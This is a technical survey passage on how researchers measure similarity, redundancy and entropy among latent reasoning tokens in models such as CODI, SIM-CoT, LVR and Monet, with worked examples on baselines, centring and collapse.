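**Layer.** The same position has a different vector at every layer, and even "the last hidden state" can be ambiguous, because many language models finish with a normalisation step and the term could mean the vector before or after it. This step rescales the vector and multiplies each entry by its own learned weight, which can change the similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98. If the weights shrink the first entry tenfold and leave the second alone, the vectors become proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their similarity is 0. The natural choice is the vector that the model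 feeds back, which the published code of Li and colleagues collects. In LT-Tuning that vector is the mixture z, so its spread doesn't measure how similar the underlying hidden states are.

**Mix of tasks.** Questions of the same type tend to have more similar hidden states, so a narrow test set gives a higher average similarity. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between instances of the same task and 0.6 between instances of different tasks. A test set with a single task then averages 0.9, while a set with 20 instances from each of five tasks averages 0.66, because only 19% of its pairs come from the same task. The single-task average shows whether latent tokens distinguish questions of the same type. The mixed average depends mostly on whether they distinguish the tasks, which takes much less information. Reporting same-task and different-task pairs separately, as *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*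 does, is more informative.

**Near-duplicate questions.** Several questions about one image, or one question about several similar images, also raise the average similarity. However, researchers who create near-duplicates on purpose know exactly what should change. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* describes a test with four sets of 512 image pairs. The question stayed the same within a pair, and an edit changed a colour, removed an object, swapped one shape for another or altered the spatial arrangement. The edit changed the correct answer in 81% to 86% of pairs, depending on the set.

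LVR's averaged latent tokens for the original and the edited image had a mean similarity above 0.9995 in every set. ReaLVR's similarities were between 0.66 and 0.87, so a model with suitable training can detect the edits. A separate test varied the brightness, contrast, rotation and cropping of images, which usually doesn't affect the answer. LVR's averaged latent tokens then had a similarity of 0.9992, so they changed more than they did under any of the four kinds of edit. The comparison is rough, since a crop or a rotation alters far more of the image than removing one object does. Still, it suggests that the little variation in LVR's latent tokens depends more on the general appearance of the image than on the detail that decides the answer. Averaging similarity over unrelated images could not have shown this, because their general appearance and their details differ at the same time.

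Li and colleagues kept only the instances in which Monet used latent reasoning, since the others have no latent tokens to include in the average. This selection could bias the result. Wang and colleagues trained Monet to predict the marker that starts latent reasoning, so whether it uses latent tokens depends on the question. If it uses them mainly for questions about small details, for example, the remaining instances will be more alike than those in the full benchmarks, and the measured similarity will be too high for the benchmarks as a whole. The selection could also make it too low.

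The same problem can arise partway through a trajectory. If some trajectories stop after six latent tokens, the figures for later positions come from fewer instances, and a rise in similarity from position 6 to position 7 may only reflect the change in which instances are included. Restricting every position to the instances that reach the last one avoids this but shrinks the sample. Inserting the start marker by hand would keep all the instances, but it would add questions that the model would normally have answered in words. Reporting how many instances were left out, and from which benchmarks, makes a similarity figure much easier to interpret.

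## Similarity between the steps of one trajectory

Researchers also compare the latent tokens of a single trajectory with one another. If the tokens after the first are almost the same vector as it, the later passes through the layers seem to have added nothing. *VITAL* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws this conclusion and describes a loop whose steps are all alike as effectively a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

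The usual tool is a matrix with one row and one column per step. Its entry for steps k and l is

T(k,l) = average over instances i of cos(z(i,k), z(i,l))

The entries on the diagonal compare each latent token with itself, so they equal 1. The average of the others is the within-sample similarity. For K steps it is

T_all = 2/(K(K − 1)) × sum of T(k,l) over all pairs with k < l

One can also average over consecutive steps only, which shows how much each pass changes the latent token:

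T_next = 1/(K − 1) × sum of T(k,k+1) for k = 1, …, K − 1

The two averages can differ a lot. Suppose a trajectory has six latent tokens and each points 20 degrees away from the one before, always turning the same way in one plane. Then T_next is 0.94, which looks like stagnation. But the first and last tokens are 100 degrees apart, with a similarity of −0.17, and T_all is 0.63. T_next should not be used alone, because small changes between consecutive tokens can add up to a large change over the trajectory.

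### Independence from cross-sample similarity

In the decomposition z(i,k) = m + p(k) + a(i) + r(i,k), tokens at the same step of different trajectories share m + p(k), whereas tokens of one trajectory share m + a(i) and differ in p(k) + r(i,k). The position effect p(k) therefore lowers within-sample similarity without contributing to the differences between instances. The instance effect a(i) contributes to those differences but is the same at every step of a trajectory, so it does not make the steps differ.

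Four toy models show that the two similarities are independent. Each model takes two instances, A and B, and produces two latent tokens for each.

| | Same for every instance | Different for each instance |
|---|---|---|
| **Same at every step** | *Constant vector* <br> A: (1, 0), (1, 0) <br> B: (1, 0), (1, 0) | *Repeated vector* <br> A: (1, 0), (1, 0) <br> B: (0, 1), (0, 1) |
| **Different at each step** | *Fixed script* <br> A: (1, 0), (0, 1) <br> B: (1, 0), (0, 1) | *Varied both ways* <br> A: (1, 0), (0, 1) <br> B: (0, 1), (1, 0) |

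Within-sample similarity is 1 for both models in the top row and 0 for both in the bottom row. Cross-sample similarity is 1 in the left column and 0 in the right. All four combinations occur, so neither number determines the other.

Within-sample similarity alone cannot show whether latent tokens depend on the input. The fixed script goes through two completely different states, so its within-sample similarity is as low as that of the model that varies both ways. But it goes through the same two states for every question, so its latent tokens carry no information about the instance. The repeated vector has high within-sample similarity because its second token repeats the first, yet either token identifies the instance.

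### Alternation, redundant endings and near-copies

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculated the step-by-step matrix for CODI and SIM-CoT. They also propose a training method, PMPS, which matches latent tokens to the hidden states of a written solution without tying each token to one step. All the models used GPT-2 with six latent tokens. They tested on 100 questions from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K in which the written steps contain only equations.

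CODI's latent tokens alternated between odd and even steps in all 100 questions. The average similarity was 0.693 among steps 1, 3 and 5 and 0.800 among steps 2, 4 and 6, but only 0.250 between the two groups. Of the 15 pairs of steps, three are odd with odd, three are even with even and nine are mixed, so T_all is 0.45. Consecutive steps are always mixed pairs, so T_next should be near 0.25. That would make CODI's trajectories look varied, even though each latent token from the third onwards resembles the one two steps earlier.

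SIM-CoT's trajectories became repetitive towards the end. Similarity averaged 0.591 among the first three latent tokens and 0.805 among the last three, and the last three were more alike than the first three in 85% of questions. The training method may explain this. SIM-CoT pairs each latent token with one written step, but 99.0% of the training problems have fewer than six steps, so at least the last token had no step to encode in almost every problem.

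VITAL gives the most extreme values. It answers questions about medical images, using Qwen3-VL-8B as its base model and up to four latent tokens. Its training adds two signals to the loss on the answer. One comes from a text decoder like SIM-CoT's. The other comes from a small network that uses each latent token to predict the features an independent medical image encoder produces for the relevant image region.

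With the answer loss alone, every pair of steps had a similarity above 0.97. Adding only the image signal lowered the similarity between the first and fourth tokens from 0.974 to 0.887, although the image target is the same at every step. With both signals, that similarity fell to 0.776, while neighbouring steps stayed closer, at 0.872 for the first two and 0.903 for the last two, so the latent tokens moved gradually away from their starting point.

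Accuracy could help show whether the near-identical steps contributed to the answers, but the VITAL paper's figures cannot settle this. The paper reports the same accuracies on three groups of test questions (45.47%, 58.31% and 56.60%) for the version trained with only the answer loss and for a model trained to answer without latent tokens. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match to the second decimal place on all three groups, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. Another comparison in the paper gives an accuracy of 41.52% without latent tokens on the first group.

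VITAL's design also makes "idle" ambiguous. The model produces the first word of its answer by passing the last latent token through the output layer, so that token must affect the answer. If all four latent tokens are nearly the same, passing the first one through the output layer may already give the same word. The later passes would then be unnecessary, even though every latent token encoded the answer.

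### Distance and its scale

Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors, and some researchers use distance instead. Wei and colleagues average it over all pairs of latent tokens in a trajectory:

mean distance = 2/(K(K − 1)) × sum of ‖zₖ − zₗ‖ over all pairs with k < l

SIM-CoT examines why Coconut's training sometimes fails when the latent trajectory gets longer, by increasing the number of written steps it replaces from one to five. In normal runs, the mean distance between latent tokens grew from 20.30 to 28.34. In one failed run with five steps, accuracy dropped to 12.5% and mean distance to 4.21. Passing the failed model's latent tokens through the output layer produced mostly numbers and almost none of the operators, such as plus and minus, needed for a calculation. With SIM-CoT's step-by-step supervision, mean distance rose to 32.81.

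A distance means little without a scale. A gap of 4 is wide between vectors of length 5 and narrow between vectors of length 50. Wei and colleagues also measured how far the latent tokens were from the average word embedding, and this supplies a scale. If two vectors are both at distance R from a centre and at distance d from each other, the cosine of the angle between them, seen from that centre, is 1 − d²/(2R²). Treating the reported averages as if they applied to every pair gives the last column:

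| Run with five steps replaced | Mean distance between tokens | Mean distance from centre | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28.34 | 28.34 | 0.50 |
| Failed | 4.21 | 39.39 | 0.99 |
| With SIM-CoT | 32.81 | 29.80 | 0.39 |

The failed run's latent tokens had moved away from the word embeddings and bunched together in one direction, rather than simply shrinking. These cosines are not comparable with the similarities for CODI or VITAL, which measure angles from the origin. The collapse and the low accuracy occurred together here, but unstable training could have caused both.

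Squared distance is the basis of a formal definition by Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*. Their method gives each latent token a target distribution over words, which blends the words of the matching written step. Each word's weight depends on its place in the step, so that the target also preserves the order. Training pulls the latent token's readout, softmax(W z), towards this target. A trajectory has collapsed at level ε if

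(1/n²) × sum of ‖zₖ − zₗ‖² over all k and l ≤ ε

where n is the number of latent tokens that have a written step to match.

Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that successful training prevents this collapse below a certain level. The argument runs backwards from the readouts. Different written steps have different targets, so if the loss is small, the readouts must differ too. But softmax(W z) changes only a little when z changes a little, so the latent tokens themselves must be some distance apart. If the average loss is at most δ, then

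average squared distance ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × ((D − 2√(2δ)) / (C‖W‖))²

D is the smallest difference between any two targets, summed over all words, and δ must be below D²/8. ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the output layer can stretch a vector (after division by a temperature setting), and C is a constant of the softmax function, at most 0.71.

For three latent tokens with D = 1, δ = 0.02 and ‖W‖ = 10, the guaranteed minimum is 0.0048. With ‖W‖ = 100, it is a hundred times smaller. The minimum must depend on ‖W‖ because multiplying W by ten and dividing every latent token by ten leaves the readouts unchanged but makes the squared distances a hundred times smaller. Interpreting a value of ε therefore requires knowing the scale of the output layer.

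The theorem does not limit cosine similarity either, because long vectors can be far apart and still point in almost the same direction. It also covers only the latent tokens that have a written step. If two of the written steps are identical, D is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Overlap between subspaces

In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask whether different latent positions serve different functions. They pair a base model with a second network, the coprocessor, which reads the base model's internal state and returns up to 16 vectors that the base model uses as inputs. The coprocessor produces these vectors in one pass, but they can be redundant in the same way as steps produced in a loop.

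For each position k, the researchers collect the vectors from all test instances in a matrix Xₖ, with one row per instance, and subtract the average. Principal component analysis then finds the smallest set of directions that accounts for at least 97% of the variance. With Pₖ for the projection onto these directions, the overlap is

H(k,l) = ‖Xₗ Pₖ‖² / ‖Xₗ‖²

One measure of the similarity between positions k and l is the share of position l's variance that lies within position k's directions. The average over different positions was 0.987 after training on web text and 0.914 after training on GSM8K. It was 0.938 on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7. Coda-Forno and colleagues take these values as a sign of redundant computation.

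However, the measure compares the directions in which each position varies across instances, not the steps of one trajectory. Suppose a model solved problems like Natalia's by keeping a running total along a single direction, with 24 at the first position and 72 at the second. The overlap across many such problems would be 1, even though the two positions held different results in each problem. The measure is undefined for a fixed script, because nothing varies and the formula divides zero by zero.

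The same study also reports the silhouette score, which is easier to relate to the table of toy models. For each vector, a is its average distance to the vectors at the same position for other instances, and b is its average distance to the vectors at the nearest other position. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all vectors. It is close to 1 if each position has its own tight cluster, and close to 0 or negative if the clusters overlap. The score was −0.17 on web text, 0.02 on GSM8K and 0.45 on Countdown. On Countdown, the clusters for different positions were therefore fairly separate, although the vectors varied in much the same directions at each position.

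Coda-Forno and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss, equal to the mean squared cosine similarity between the vectors of a trajectory. At a high setting on Countdown, overlap fell to 0.55 and the silhouette score rose to 0.99, which means that a typical vector was about a hundred times closer to vectors at the same position for other questions than to those at any other position. In relative terms, the penalty had moved the model towards the fixed script. Accuracy on Countdown still rose, so the small differences between questions may have been enough, but the penalty does not encourage those differences, because a fixed script of perpendicular vectors would minimise it.

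### Repetition because the work is finished

A computation can stop changing because it is complete. For example, we can find the square root of 2 by starting with a guess x and repeatedly replacing it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142 and then 1.4142 again, to four decimal places. Further passes are redundant only because the earlier ones already found the answer. If we use 9 in place of 2, the same rule settles at 3. The final states are identical within each run but differ between runs, like the repeated vector in the table.

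Suleymanzade and colleagues construct a latent trajectory that behaves in this way. It finds out which points in a network can be reached from a starting point. One half of each latent token marks the points just reached, and the other half marks all the points reached so far. If A leads to B and B leads to C, a search from A goes as follows:

| Step | Just reached (A, B, C) | Reached so far (A, B, C) |
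|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The token stays the same from step 3 onwards because there is nothing left to find. It holds the complete result, and a different network would usually produce a different result. The proof shows what latent tokens can do, but a trained model need not follow the same procedure.

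There is some evidence that trained models finish computing before they stop producing latent tokens. Wei and colleagues observe that after SIM-CoT reaches the correct answer, it continues to produce latent tokens that only repeat the final prediction. They omit these tokens from their illustrations and do not count them. Such spare tokens must be common, since most GSM8K-Aug problems have two to four steps. Finished computation could therefore partly explain the similar endings that Li, Chen and colleagues found in SIM-CoT.

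But a trajectory can also settle too early. In an example from the PMPS paper, a brooch costs $500 for materials, $800 for the jeweller, and 10% of their total for insurance. The steps are 500 + 800 = 1300, 1300 × 0.1 = 130 and 1300 + 130 = 1430. SIM-CoT's last three latent tokens all had 1300 as their most likely word, and the model answered 1330. The step-by-step matrix would look the same if that word had been 1430, the correct answer, in all three.

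Two checks could help show whether the tokens repeat because the model has finished reasoning or because they never did anything. One is whether the settled token contains the answer to its own question, and the other is whether problems with more steps take longer to settle. A model that always settles at the second step, however long the problem, probably isn't settling because it has finished. Deleting the repeated tokens would be less informative, because the answer could survive in either case.

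### CODI's alternation

CODI's six latent tokens amount to two repeated states, yet it performs well, which is hard to reconcile with the view that redundant latent tokens are idle. In the PMPS comparison on GSM8K-Aug, CODI scored 40.86% with GPT-2, close to the 42.50% of a model that writes out its steps. Wei and colleagues report 19.1% for GPT-2 trained to answer directly. The gain does not prove that CODI uses its latent tokens, because CODI also trains on written solutions, which could improve its direct answers.

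Li and colleagues attribute the alternation in the PMPS paper to a lack of guidance, since CODI's extra loss leaves the latent tokens themselves unsupervised. In their account, the loop then settles into a degenerate solution in which each latent token moves away from the one before. They do not test this mechanism, but it is mathematically plausible, because a repeated computation can alternate between two values instead of settling on one. For example, starting from 2 and repeatedly dividing 6 by the previous result gives 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on.

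The brooch example suggests another possibility, that the two groups of latent tokens have different functions. CODI's even-numbered tokens all had 130, the correct cost of the insurance, as their most likely word, while the odd-numbered ones gave mostly punctuation. The even tokens may store a value while the odd ones do work that does not show up as words. If so, the even tokens are specific to the question even though they are so similar to each other. But 1300 was not among the three most likely words at any step, and CODI, too, gave the wrong answer of 1330.

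Attention measurements give some indirect evidence that CODI underuses its latent tokens. Suleymanzade and colleagues trained CODI and MUX with Llama 3.2 1B and measured the last layer's attention to the latent tokens as the model began its answer. They divided this by the attention the tokens would receive if it were spread evenly over all earlier positions. At the last position before the number in the answer, the ratio was 0.295 for CODI and 0.544 for MUX. CODI may therefore get much of its answer directly from the question. But the low ratio doesn't prove this, because earlier layers may already have moved information out of the latent tokens, and a little attention can be enough to copy one number.

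An intervention could decide between these accounts if it replaces whole groups of latent tokens. If three even tokens all store 130, replacing one leaves two copies, so the answer may not change even though the model depends on the stored value. Researchers would have to replace all three even tokens with those from another question while holding the odd ones fixed, and then do the reverse. If only the even-token swap shifts the answer towards the other question's answer, the even tokens carry the value. If neither swap has any effect, and swapping all six tokens has none either, CODI's accuracy does not depend on question-specific information in its latent tokens.

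## How high a similarity has to be to mean anything

A similarity of 0.95 would be very high for vectors that point in random directions, but it can be low for the hidden states of a language model. In a hypothetical example from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), two randomly chosen words have an average similarity of 0.99, so a similarity of 0.95 among the hidden states of one word in different sentences means that these states differ more than those of unrelated words. A similarity should therefore be compared with a baseline, which for hidden states is usually far above zero.

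### The common direction

The baseline is high because hidden states share a common component, which raises the cosine between every pair. In the decomposition z(i,k) = m + p(k) + a(i) + r(i,k), this component is the overall mean m, or m + p(k) for latent tokens at a single position. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare the effect to looking at a distant galaxy, whose stars may be very far apart but all lie in almost the same direction from Earth.

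Ethayarajh found that the average similarity between random words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured the similarity of 5,000 random pairs of hidden states at each layer of 21 models. The average exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers of every model and reached 0.99 in Qwen3-8B. But in four of the five model families it dropped sharply in the last two layers, and latent tokens come from the last layer. The baseline for latent tokens must therefore be the average similarity of random pairs from the same model and layer.

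The baseline for a similarity score must come from the same kind of vector as the score itself. *Lost in State Space* (2026) illustrates this with Mamba, a language model that keeps a running state instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats, pizza and quantum mechanics, the final states had an average similarity of 0.9999. The model's outputs, averaged over each sentence, had a similarity of 0.453.

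Training can also change the baseline. CODI's latent tokens come from a version of GPT-2, but the odd and even tokens have an average similarity of only 0.25, so the very high baseline of ordinary GPT-2 does not apply to them.

A direction common to all hidden states can't explain why the latent tokens in Monet, LVR and Mirage were so alike, because it would also have raised the similarity of the states after the input, which Li and colleagues found to be low. But the latent tokens all follow the same start marker, so they may share a direction of their own. This would make them more similar without removing anything specific to the instance.

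Hidden states can be very similar and still carry a lot of information. Holmström and colleagues gave their models the same sentences in ten languages. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, two of 4,096 directions accounted for at least 98% of the variance. A probe could not distinguish the languages from those two directions, but a probe on the remaining directions identified the language with 96% to 99% accuracy. A strong common direction also doesn't seem to harm a model. The two families that best transferred skills from English to other languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, also had the most extreme scores on the measures of shared direction.

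### A few large coordinates

The common direction may lie mostly along a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution is easy to calculate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for four language models with 768 coordinates per hidden state. In layers 10 and 11 of one of them, XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99% of the average similarity between random words.

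Large coordinates can also determine which pairs look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the three coordinates that contributed most to similarity in GPT-2's last layer, the similarities calculated from the other 765 explained only 23% of the variance in the original similarities.

The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity have much less influence on the model's output. Timkey and van Schijndel found this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how much the predicted word probabilities changed. Two latent tokens could therefore have a similarity of 0.99 because of one coordinate that has little effect on the output, while differing in many that affect it more.

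Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the vectors, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. Brzozowski and Chung would only subtract the mean, because the effect of the division depends on the coordinate system in which the model happens to store its vectors. For latent tokens, a simple check is to recalculate the similarity without the largest coordinates and report both figures.

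### From similarity to the size of the instance part

Suppose that each latent token at some position is the sum of a common vector c and an instance part eᵢ:

zᵢ = c + eᵢ

Let every instance part be r times as long as c, and at right angles both to c and to the other instance parts. Independent random vectors with thousands of entries come close to the last condition. For two different instances, three of the four products in zᵢ · zⱼ are then zero, which leaves ‖c‖². Each latent token has a squared length of ‖c‖² + r²‖c‖². Every cosine is therefore

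cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) = ‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + r²‖c‖²) = 1 / (1 + r²)

| r | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 |

An instance-specific part one tenth as long as the common vector can still carry a lot of information. If both are spread evenly over the coordinates, an entry that averages 5 typically varies by about 0.5 between instances, a difference that rounding to bfloat16 would not erase. The graph vectors that Di Francesco and colleagues studied, with residuals of 4% to 12%, also fit the formula.

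Solving for r gives

r = √(1/S − 1)

where S is the measured similarity. If the instance parts overlap, the portion they share counts towards c. The conversion is useful because differences close to 1 are larger than they look. Between 0.99 and 0.9999, the instance part shrinks tenfold. Ethayarajh adjusts for the baseline by subtracting it from the measured similarity, which gives −0.04 in the example of 0.95 against 0.99. In terms of r, the comparison is 0.23 against 0.10, so the instance part is more than twice as long as the baseline's.

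Averaging tokens before comparing them raises the similarity, and the formula can show by how much. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models the hidden states of ordinary text in the same way, as a shared vector plus random noise. Averaging over n tokens keeps the shared vector and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the similarity rises to 1/(1 + r²/n). With r = 0.5, the similarity is 0.80 for single tokens and 0.97 for averages of eight tokens.

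Averaging probably explains little of the gap between LVR's similarity of 0.85 on VisCoT and about 0.99 for its averaged tokens on BLINK. LVR's latent tokens are nearly the same at every step, so the parts specific to each instance are far from independent across steps, and averaging cancels little of them.

### Subtracting the mean

One fix is to centre the vectors, by subtracting their average from each one, before calculating the cosines. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) centre their vectors before every measurement for this reason in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*.

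Brzozowski and Chung measured the effect of centring in Pythia-160m, a small language model. They sorted hidden states from its sixth layer into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The mean similarity between centres was 0.362 without centring and 0.002 with it. In DinoV2, an image model, centring reduced the mean similarity from 0.298 to −0.001. They describe the centred values as consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions.

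But centred vectors have a mean similarity close to zero almost regardless of how they are spread. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves an exact identity for K centred vectors v₁, …, v_K of equal length ℓ:

1. Centred vectors sum to zero, so 0 = ‖v₁ + … + v_K‖².
2. Multiplying out gives 0 = Kℓ² + K(K − 1)ℓ² × (mean cosine).
3. Therefore the mean cosine is −1/(K − 1).

A hundred centred latent tokens of equal length have a mean similarity of −0.01, whatever the model has learned. For 4,096 cluster centres, the number in one of Brzozowski and Chung's language-model experiments, the mean would be −0.0002. Unequal lengths change these values slightly, but a mean near zero is still not evidence that the vectors are evenly spread.

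Three sets of four vectors show how much the mean can miss:

| Centred vectors | Pairwise cosines | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | −1 twice, 0 four times | −1/3 |
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (−1, 0) | 1 twice, −1 four times | −1/3 |
| (0.01, 0), (−0.01, 0), (0, 0.01), (0, −0.01) | −1 twice, 0 four times | −1/3 |

The top row has a different vector for each of four instances. In the middle row, the vectors differ only between two groups of instances. The bottom row is the top row shrunk a hundredfold, as might happen if latent tokens collapsed across instances. Cosines don't depend on length, so after centring they are the same in the bottom row as in the top row and don't reveal the collapse.

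Abrahao discovered the problem in an earlier version of the same research, which had sorted words into ten categories and found a mean cosine of −0.10 between the centred averages of their hidden states. This was close to the −0.111 that perfectly symmetrical averages would have given, so it looked like structure the model had learned. But random categories scored as well or better. *IsoScore* (2021) had already warned that centring pushes the mean cosine towards the value for a perfectly uniform spread.

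Ethayarajh's method subtracts a baseline similarity. Here, the baseline has to come from hidden states other than the latent tokens, such as the state after the input. Cross-sample similarity is already an average over random pairs of latent tokens, so subtracting a baseline from random pairs of the same tokens would give zero by construction.

### What to report instead

Centring is still useful if researchers report something other than the mean cosine. They can divide the typical length of the centred vectors by the length of the mean vector. This gives the residual ratio r, which measures how large the differences between instances are, something centred cosines leave out. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure, the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the uncentred vectors. In the model above, this equals 1/√(1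 + r²), so it is about 0.98 when r is 0.2.

Abrahao suggests looking at the spread of the pairwise cosines. In the table, the top and middle rows have equal means but different spreads. Independent random directions in 4,096 dimensions give cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a much larger spread means that the vectors form groups or span only a few directions.

A large spread may not reflect anything meaningful. Abrahao clustered the average hidden states of individual words and compared the clusters' tightness with that of random groupings of the same words. The gap was very large, but random points with the same covariance and no linguistic content reproduced 57% to 92% of it. Any spread should therefore be compared with that of random vectors with the same covariance.

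Comparing related with unrelated instances is more informative, because instances are grouped independently of their vectors. The centring identity fixes the overall mean but not the difference between the two groups. For example, LVR's averaged latent tokens on BLINK had a similarity of 0.996 within tasks and 0.991 between tasks. Suppose that 0.991 of the squared length is common to all instances. Then 0.005 is common to instances of the same task, and 0.004 is specific to each instance. Subtracting the common vector would leave a similarity of roughly 0.005/0.009 = 0.56 between two instances of the same task, and close to zero between instances of different tasks. The small raw difference of 0.005 is therefore more than half of the remaining variation, which helps explain why a linear probe could identify the task so reliably.

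Rankings can also reduce the influence of the common direction. Holmström and colleagues tested a measure based on whether a hidden state's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. Centring changed it by at most 0.010 for single tokens, but by up to 0.127 when they first averaged each sentence's tokens. They recommend reporting any such score with the average similarity of random pairs and the number of directions the vectors fill.

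### Generated and reference latents on VisCoT

For models trained to match reference latents, the similarity among the references is another baseline, because a model that matched them perfectly would produce latent tokens exactly as varied as they are. Viveiros and colleagues made this comparison for the four models they ran on 300 VisCoT instances. They computed each instance's reference latents with the model's own training method, then let the model generate its latent tokens as usual. To compare two instances, they joined each one's latent tokens into one long vector. If all the tokens have the same norm, this gives the same result as averaging the similarities at each position, so it does not inflate the similarity as averaging the tokens would.

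The last two columns convert the measured similarities with the formula for r, again with LanteRn and Monet before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Similarity, generated | Similarity, references | r, generated | r, references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1.42 |
| LVR | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 1.88 |
| LanteRn | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Monet | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

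In ILVR, LVR and LanteRn, the generated latent tokens are much more similar to one another than the reference tokens are. LVR has the widest gap. The instance part is almost twice as long as the common vector in its references, but less than half as long in its generated tokens. The baseline also depends on the questions. LanteRn's references had a similarity of 0.90 on the rotated-shape puzzles that Viveiros and colleagues used for retraining, so a baseline from one dataset should not be applied to another.

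A model could produce latent tokens that vary less than the references simply because it cannot predict them. If the matching loss is squared distance, an uncertain model does best by predicting the average of the plausible targets. If the targets (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely, that average is (0.5, 0.5), whichever one is correct. The latent tokens would then cluster around the average reference even though the references were varied.

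Viveiros and colleagues next checked whether the remaining variation helped identify the right reference. They ranked all 300 references by their similarity to each instance's generated latent tokens and looked for that instance's own reference among the top ten. Guessing would succeed 3.3% of the time. The success rate was 6.9% for ILVR, 10.0% for LVR, 6.3% for LanteRn and 7.0% for Monet.

These rates are poor, but LVR's 10% is about 30 correct matches, where guessing would average 10. Its latent tokens therefore probably contain some information about the relevant image region. The ranking may understate how much, because references that happen to lie near the common direction of the generated latent tokens will rank highly for every instance. Centring both sets before ranking would remove that advantage.

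Viveiros and colleagues also calculated a preference score, the percentage of comparisons in which an instance's generated latent tokens are closer to those of another instance than to their own reference. The score was 99.0% for ILVR, 99.6% for LVR and 100% for LanteRn and Monet. They give the chance level as 50%.

This result is weaker evidence of poor matching than it looks. Suppose that each generated latent token were the sum of its reference and a vector three times as long that all the tokens share, with the shared vector and all the references at right angles to one another. Two generated tokens would have a similarity of 0.90, while each would have a similarity of only 0.32 to its own reference. The preference score would be 100% even though every token contained an exact copy of its reference. The ranking test would still find the right reference every time, so the models' low success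 rates on that test are better evidence of poor matching.

Comparing consecutive steps gave a similar result. In all four models, consecutive generated latent tokens became more similar as the trajectory went on. The references for ILVR, LVR and LanteRn had lower similarities between steps, and these stayed stable.

Part of the decline in similarity across the generated latent tokens comes from errors that build up as LVR continues from its own latents. When LVR generated every step itself, the similarity between a latent token and its reference fell from 0.484 at the first position to 0.430 at the seventh. When Viveiros and colleagues gave it reference latents for the first five positions, the similarity at the seventh was 0.479. But accumulated errors can't be the main problem, because the match was already poor at the first position, before any could have built up.

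### Why 0.91 proves nothing about Monet

The references Monet was trained to reproduce have a similarity of 0.96 across instances, compared with 0.91 for its own latent tokens. Perfect training would have made the tokens more alike, so a similarity of 0.91 alone can't show that they have collapsed across instances, at least not relative to the references.

The reason is probably that Monet's references are the last hidden states of a teacher model, which generates them one after another, whereas the other three models match image features. Monet's references can therefore have the strong common direction typical of hidden states. Monet is also the only one of the four models for which the two sets of vectors being compared are of the same kind.

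The teacher may also explain why Monet's latents converge across steps. Monet's reference latents grow more alike from step to step too, unlike those of the other three models. So the convergence that Li and colleagues saw in Monet's heat maps could be something the model learned from its targets, rather than a fault that appeared when it began to run on its own latent tokens.

Monet's latent tokens vary more than the references, but the 7.0% success rate in the ranking test indicates that little of this variation points towards the right target. The references may still be informative despite their similarity of 0.96, which leaves room for an instance part a fifth as long as the common vector. Viveiros and colleagues ran separate interventions to test whether the model's answers depend on the latent tokens. LVR's similarity of 0.85 is stronger evidence of collapse across instances than Monet's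 0.91, because LVR's references have a similarity of only 0.22.

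## Entropy along a latent trajectory

Researchers who report the entropy of latent tokens may be measuring any of at least four quantities. Each describes how spread out a distribution is, but the distributions differ:

| Quantity | What the distribution covers | Low when |
|---|---|---|
| Readout entropy | words the output layer would predict | one word has nearly all the probability |
| Spectral entropy | directions that a set of latent tokens fills | the tokens lie along one line |
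| Differential entropy | values that a randomly sampled latent token could take | the sampling noise is small |
| Evidence entropy | explanations or image regions for one question | one explanation or region dominates |

These quantities can move in opposite directions, and none of them measures on its own how far latent tokens depend on the question.

### Readout entropy

The most common version passes a latent token z through the model's output layer, as if the model were about to produce a word:

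p = softmax(W z / τ)

Readout entropy is the Shannon entropy of p. The temperature τ is usually 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one word is certain, to 15.6 bits, when all words are equally likely.

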